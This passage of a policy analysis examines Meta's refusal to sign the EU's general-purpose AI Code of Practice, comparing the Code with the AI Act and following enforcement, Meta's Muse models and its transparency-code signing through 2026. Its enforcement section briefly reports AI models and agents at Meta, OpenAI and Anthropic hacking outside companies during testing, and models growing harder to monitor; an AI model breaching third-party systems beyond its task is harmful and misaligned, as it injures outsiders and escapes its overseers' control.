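Kaplan didn't name any measure in his statement. In September Meta sent a three-page paper to the German economy ministry. The paper's summary in the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025) lists only requests to change whole documents, including the GPAI Code and the Commission's guidelines. Meta's request for consistency with copyright law suggests that copyright was one of its concerns. For the rest, the best available test is to compare the measures that other critics singled out with the law.

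Meta's case is strongest on outside evaluation. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). It doesn't specify who should do this, and Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", which leaves developers a choice. When the Code's first draft called for independent testing before release, The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for such external audits.

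The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the requirement. Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or unless they have searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, they must also give outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. There are good reasons for these requirements, since a company testing its own product has an interest in the result. But Kaplan is right that they add to the law, because nobody could work them out from Article 55 alone.

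The Code's Safety and Security chapter asks signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level up to the board, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". Article 55 of the AI Act mentions neither, although recital 114 gives governance processes as an example of how to manage risk.

Article 55 already requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The GPAI Code mostly adds detail to this requirement by setting specific deadlines, most of which match those that Article 73 sets for providers of high-risk systems.

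| Incident | Deadline for a first report under the GPAI Code | Deadline for high-risk systems under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

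The deadlines run from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The Code adds the cybersecurity category to the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, but not a model's theft alone. Article 55 separately requires developers to protect their models against theft, so requiring them to report it is a modest extension. Fixed deadlines also give companies more certainty than a requirement to report without "undue delay".

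On copyright, Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU law and, in particular, for respecting opt-outs by rights-holders who don't want their work mined for data. Much of the copyright chapter applies this to web crawlers, the programs that collect training data. Signatories must obey robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. They must not break through technical barriers such as paywalls, and must avoid sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent pirates. The chapter goes further by requiring signatories to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, which is easy to defend because copying a protected work in an output can itself infringe copyright. It also requires them to name a contact for complaints, which is a new obligation but costs little.

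Elon Musk's company xAI called this chapter's provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The German authors' alliance Initiative Urheberrecht, in its *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice* (2025), thought the protection too weak. It wanted a binding list of opt-out methods and considered robots.txt outdated.

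The GPAI Code exceeds the wording of the AI Act in places, above all on outside evaluation, but "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration. Article 56 requires the drafters to cover measures and procedures for managing systemic risk, so lawmakers expected them to supply details that Article 55 lacks. The code is also voluntary and can't add to the law, so a company that refuses to sign only has to meet the requirements of the AI Act.

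Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty also has some basis. The safety chapter calls for "appropriate" measures and "state-of-the-art" methods, and defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. Signatories decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, but the AI Office may later disagree. The chapter also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The people who drafted the chapter feared that hundreds of models would soon pass the AI Act's computing threshold, far more than they had written it for, and urged the Commission to update it.

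But refusing to sign doesn't remove any of this uncertainty. Without the GPAI Code, Meta still has to decide what counts as "adequate" security or a sufficient evaluation, with less guidance and no promise about how the AI Office will judge its choice. That September, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank and a prominent critic of EU technology regulation, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Yet he said that the codes and guidelines for GPAI models "have clarified responsibilities", as Kroet reported.

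### What signing would mean for an open-weight developer

Kaplan's February remark about open-source models raises a harder problem. If a company publishes a model's weights and researchers later discover that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company can only take down the download page and warn people. If the model ran only on the company's servers, the company could block the dangerous requests or switch the model off.

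Under the GPAI Code, signatories whose models pose unacceptable risks must restrict, withdraw or recall them "as necessary". The Code doesn't explain how a developer could recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. In practice, an open-weight developer would have to do almost all of its safety work before release. Its safeguards have to withstand attempts to remove them through further training, and its risk assessment has to leave a margin in case they fail. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights may be able to train the refusals away. For a sufficiently capable model, the developer would therefore have to show that the risk is acceptable even without the refusals, or not release the weights.

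This is a heavier burden than a closed developer has. Kaplan was right to notice it, but most of it comes from the AI Act, whose upper-tier duties also cover open models. Meta would face the same problem with a dangerous model whether or not it signed the Code.

In several places the GPAI Code is more accommodating to open models. The duty to guard a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them, and doesn't apply to a model weaker than one that people can already download. Publishing the weights is also an accepted way of giving outside researchers access, and the suggested safeguards include delaying public downloads while the developer watches how a smaller group uses the model. Meta could also skip the independent evaluation of a new Llama for a particular risk by using Llama 3.1 405B as a reference, if the new model posed no more of that risk and Meta had no reason to doubt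 that the older one was acceptable. This would be little help with a new flagship, which Meta would presumably want to be more capable.

Several publishers of open-weight models, including Mistral, IBM and France's Pleias, signed the Code. Their signatures show that releasing open weights does not by itself prevent a company from signing, but they are weak evidence about Meta's situation because companies with small models can ignore the safety chapter. Kaplan's use of the word "Western" suggests he was worried about Chinese competitors. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the Commission's list of signatories, but the AI Act also applies to any models they offer in the EU.

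### The Commission's reply and the other developers

The Commission answered that Meta was free to refuse but would have to prove its compliance in another way. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman, said that companies that don't sign might face more scrutiny from the AI Office. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, these companies have to report the measures they have taken and explain why the measures are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the GPAI Code in a "gap analysis". They may also receive more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing.

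This is a reasonable way to treat a company that hasn't explained its methods, but it also makes Kaplan's objection stronger than the word "voluntary" suggests. If Meta has to account for each difference between its own practices and the GPAI Code, it is also judged against the measures that go beyond the AI Act. Meta can depart from those measures, but it has to justify doing so to the regulator.

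Most of Meta's competitors chose to sign the GPAI Code. Before Meta refused, OpenAI and Mistral had announced that they would sign. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters "it's likely we will sign", and Microsoft did. Google followed at the end of July, although Walker had criticised the draft. It warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Anthropic, Amazon and IBM signed too. On 1 August the Commission confirmed the GPAI Code as an official way to demonstrate compliance and announced some 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The official list had 21 full signatories in September 2026, and Meta was not among them.

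Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The administration's opposition to the Code may have made it easier for Meta to refuse, but Google and Microsoft could have counted on the same support.

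xAI took a middle course. It signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta could have made a similar choice, because the Commission had clarified before the refusal that companies could opt out of individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted. If copyright was the problem, Meta could have signed the other two chapters, and if it was outside evaluation, Meta could have left out the safety chapter. It rejected all three, including a transparency chapter that consists largely of a documentation form. That suggests Kaplan's general complaint about Europe's direction mattered at least as much to Meta as any particular measure.

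## August 2025 to December 2026: what followed from the refusal

Meta's refusal did not release it from any duty in the AI Act. The rules for GPAI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, two weeks after Kaplan's announcement. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, models released in the EU on or after that date must comply from the start, while developers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026.

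Llama 4 came out in April 2025, so Meta has until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. Llama 3.1 405B has the same deadline. Muse Spark, the first of a new family of Meta models, followed in April 2026 and gets no extra time to comply. The duties apply from the day Meta offers it in the EU, although the AI Office could not have fined Meta for ignoring them before August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported the August change as the end of the grace period, which is right for Muse Spark but a year early for Llama 4.

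The refusal therefore had little effect on Meta at first, though the company did give up some help. In the first year the AI Office planned to work closely with developers, "in particular those who adhere" to the GPAI Code, according to a Commission text on EUbusiness. Signatories also have a taskforce, which first met in January 2026. Kaplan had complained of legal uncertainty, but Meta has no seat on the taskforce, where its competitors can discuss what the Code's vaguer terms mean in practice.

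### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, whose 2024 revenue was about $164.5 billion, 3% would be nearly $5 billion. Wilson Sonsini warns that a company can also be fined for ignoring a request, answering it inaccurately or withholding access to a model.

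An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex covers how developers give the Commission that access, and the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint to carry out an evaluation. Meta's strongest objection to the GPAI Code was to its measure on outside evaluators. By not signing, Meta avoided a promise to use them, but it can't prevent an outside evaluation that the Commission orders.

The European Commission's help desk for the AI Act describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice and says that the office may use its formal powers when those are not sufficient. The help desk does not limit the dialogues to signatories, so Meta may have taken part in them. The AI Office's capacity is also in doubt. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing and budget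 inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising GPAI models by 2030.

Meta had asked German ministries in 2025 for a pause in implementing the AI Act, and the "Stop the Clock" executives had wanted two more years for both the high-risk and GPAI rules. Lawmakers granted part of this in the AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council had given its final approval by July 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). The main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The AI Omnibus did not change the GPAI duties or their enforcement date, so Meta got no delay as a model developer.

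### The first requests for information

On 5 August 2026, three days after the AI Office gained its powers, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in July. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described Meta's as the third in recent weeks.

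The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and connects them to the incidents at all three companies. The Commission did not name the recipients. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, so receiving one does not mean a company is suspected of anything.

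Meta may well have received one of these requests, since it is a large developer and had just reported one of the incidents. But Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), summarising a Euractiv report, states that copyright questions went to more than 30 companies and security questions to a smaller group. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the security questions had not gone to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral whether they were on the list, and none had replied when it published.

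In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Nemko Digital adds that the Commission asked what access developers give to outside evaluators and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations. A company that refused to sign the GPAI Code may therefore still have to tell the AI Office whether it uses outside evaluators.

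Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's expectations in similar terms. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that the Office expects a developer to have signed the GPAI Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is one lawyer's reading, and his firm sells compliance services. If he is right, the AI Office is measuring every developer against the Code, as the Commission's advice on gap analyses had implied, and Meta gained less from refusing to sign than it might have hoped.

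The follow-up requests that journalists have traced went to companies that signed the code. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission asked both for more information in November. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

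Signing the GPAI Code does not protect a company from formal questions, but that does not show that Meta did better by staying out. The two July incidents drew far more attention than Meta's, and the AI Office may have sent Meta questions that neither side has disclosed. By early December 2026 the Office had announced no action against Meta, but it had held its powers for only four months and had not announced a fine against anyone else either.

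The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption covers all three companies, and some lawyers argue that it puts incidents during testing out of the AI Office's reach. If they are right, the AI Office would have trouble acting on Meta's incident even if Meta had signed the code.

### Meta signs a different code

In July 2026 Meta signed a different voluntary code under the AI Act from the one it had refused. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Transparency Code) sets out ways to mark and label text, images, audio and video made with AI. Markus Reinisch, still Meta's vice president of public policy for Europe, announced the decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. A reader who saw only the first half of that headline could easily think Meta had changed its mind about the GPAI Code.

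The GPAI Code covers Articles 53 and 55, which govern how a developer documents, trains, tests and protects a model, while the Transparency Code covers Article 50, which governs what people are told about a product's output. Under Article 50, companies whose products generate content must mark it so that software can recognise it as artificial, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that. Meta could follow the Transparency Code fully without telling the AI Office anything about how it trained Muse Spark or what dangers it tested for.

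Signing was also easy for Meta. Reinisch wrote that the company had been working on labels since February 2024 and already belonged to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that develops technical standards for tracing where content comes from. More than 180 organisations signed, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Omnibus gave products on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

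Reinisch also warned against online content carrying "a growing array of different labels and disclosures" that overwhelm people and make regulation more complicated for companies. He has a point about visible labels, which people may learn to ignore if they appear on every lightly edited photo. The concern applies much less to machine-readable marks, because users don't see them unless an app displays them.

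Meta has a practical reason to stay on good terms with the AI Office over Article 50. National authorities enforce the article for most companies, but the AI Office enforces it when the same company makes both the product and the underlying model, or when the product is part of a very large online platform. Meta AI meets both conditions because it is built on Meta's own models and offered inside Facebook and Instagram.

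Both codes are voluntary, and under both a company that doesn't sign has to explain its alternative. Meta accepted that arrangement in 2026, which weakens the explanation that it refused to sign in 2025 because it objected to the arrangement in principle. Either Meta's objection was more about the contents of the GPAI Code than its all-or-nothing rejection suggested, or the politics of signing had changed.

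### From Llama to Muse

Meta had based its case for lighter treatment on publishing its best models. It stopped doing so in 2026, starting with the first Muse Spark, which was closed. When Meta released version 1.3 in September, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

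It did so on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. Three days earlier, Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). Kitson reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary and that its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had cited security and performance.

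The AI Act's open-source exemption requires published weights, so neither the first Muse Spark nor Muse Wonder, both closed models, can qualify. If Meta offers them in the EU, it must meet all of Article 53, and the upper-tier duties as well if the models pose systemic risk. Meta has not published their training compute, but Wang compared version 1.3 with the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and a model of that standard probably took at least 10^25 operations to train.

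Muse Spark Open is harder to place. It has 816 billion parameters, but it uses only 42 billion of them to process each token, and the amount of computation depends mainly on the smaller number. The rule of thumb that gave the total for Llama 3.1 405B shows how much training text would take the new model to the threshold:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.2 × 10^10) ≈ 4 × 10^13

That is about 40 trillion tokens, or two and a half times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. With Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, Muse Spark Open would have needed only about 3.9 × 10^24 operations and stayed in the lower tier. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), does not give the number of tokens. The formula also leaves out computation for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, which counts towards the total under recital 111. Developers of models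 for coding and agentic work tend to do a lot of both.

Even if the model fell below the threshold, the Commission could put it in the upper tier because of its capabilities. Meta has called it the most capable American open-weight model, which could make that decision harder to contest.

The licence is a second obstacle. Meta released the weights under its own Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers, but presumably not all, use the model without paying. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, also drew attention to the conditions. Meta's summary suggests that this licence, like Llama's, would not satisfy the Commission's guidelines, though the exact wording would settle the matter.

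| Model | Release | Weights | When the duties apply in the EU | Can the open-source exemption help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open | By 2 August 2027 | No, on the Commission's reading of Llama's licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | From release there | No |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open | From release there | Only if it poses no systemic risk and its licence qualifies, which looks unlikely |
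| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | From release there | No |

The exemption would make little difference to Meta anyway. It would remove some documentation duties and the need to appoint an EU representative, but Meta already has a large Irish subsidiary. A smaller model has a better chance of staying in the lower tier. AiSeek mentions an earlier open-weight Muse model called Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, which by the same arithmetic would reach the threshold only after training on about 56 trillion tokens. Glimmer's licence would probably determine whether it qualifies for the exemption.

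These duties apply only if Meta places the models on the EU market, which includes giving them away. Muse Spark Open is multimodal, the type of model that Meta had withheld from EU developers since 2024. Its announcement lists Hugging Face and the big cloud companies as places to download the weights and does not mention the EU. This omission doesn't show that Meta has dropped the restriction, because Meta put the earlier restriction in the Llama use policy.

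### What remains of the argument for openness

Clegg had argued that open models were safer and kept a few large companies from controlling the technology. Meta still made a version of this argument when it announced Muse Spark Open, writing that open weights help safety work advance "across the field". But it also wrote that they carry "their own considerations", and that it had given the model extra safety training because of them. This is close to the EU's reasoning for not exempting the most powerful open models in the AI Act.

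Meta can consistently hold both views, since a company may reasonably publish a strong model and hold back a stronger one until it knows more about the dangers. But Meta can no longer easily ask for lighter rules for its flagship on the grounds that the model is open, so for Muse Wonder it is in the same position as OpenAI and Google.

The change also removes one reason to stay out of the GPAI Code, because the commitments that were hardest for an open-weight developer are much easier to keep with a closed model. Even the release of Muse Spark Open resembled the staged release that the Code suggests, since Meta ran version 1.2 on its own servers for at least six weeks before publishing the weights.

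Meta has not published a comparison of its practices with the GPAI Code. The nearest equivalent is its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, an internal policy for the most severe risks. Meta wrote that Muse Spark Open met the framework's thresholds for release, put the detailed results in the model card, and promised a full evaluation report. Signatories of the Code also write a framework and choose their own thresholds, so Meta may already be doing much of what the Code's safety chapter requires. But signatories have also agreed to send their frameworks and reports to the AI Office and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators, and Meta mentioned neither step in its announcement.
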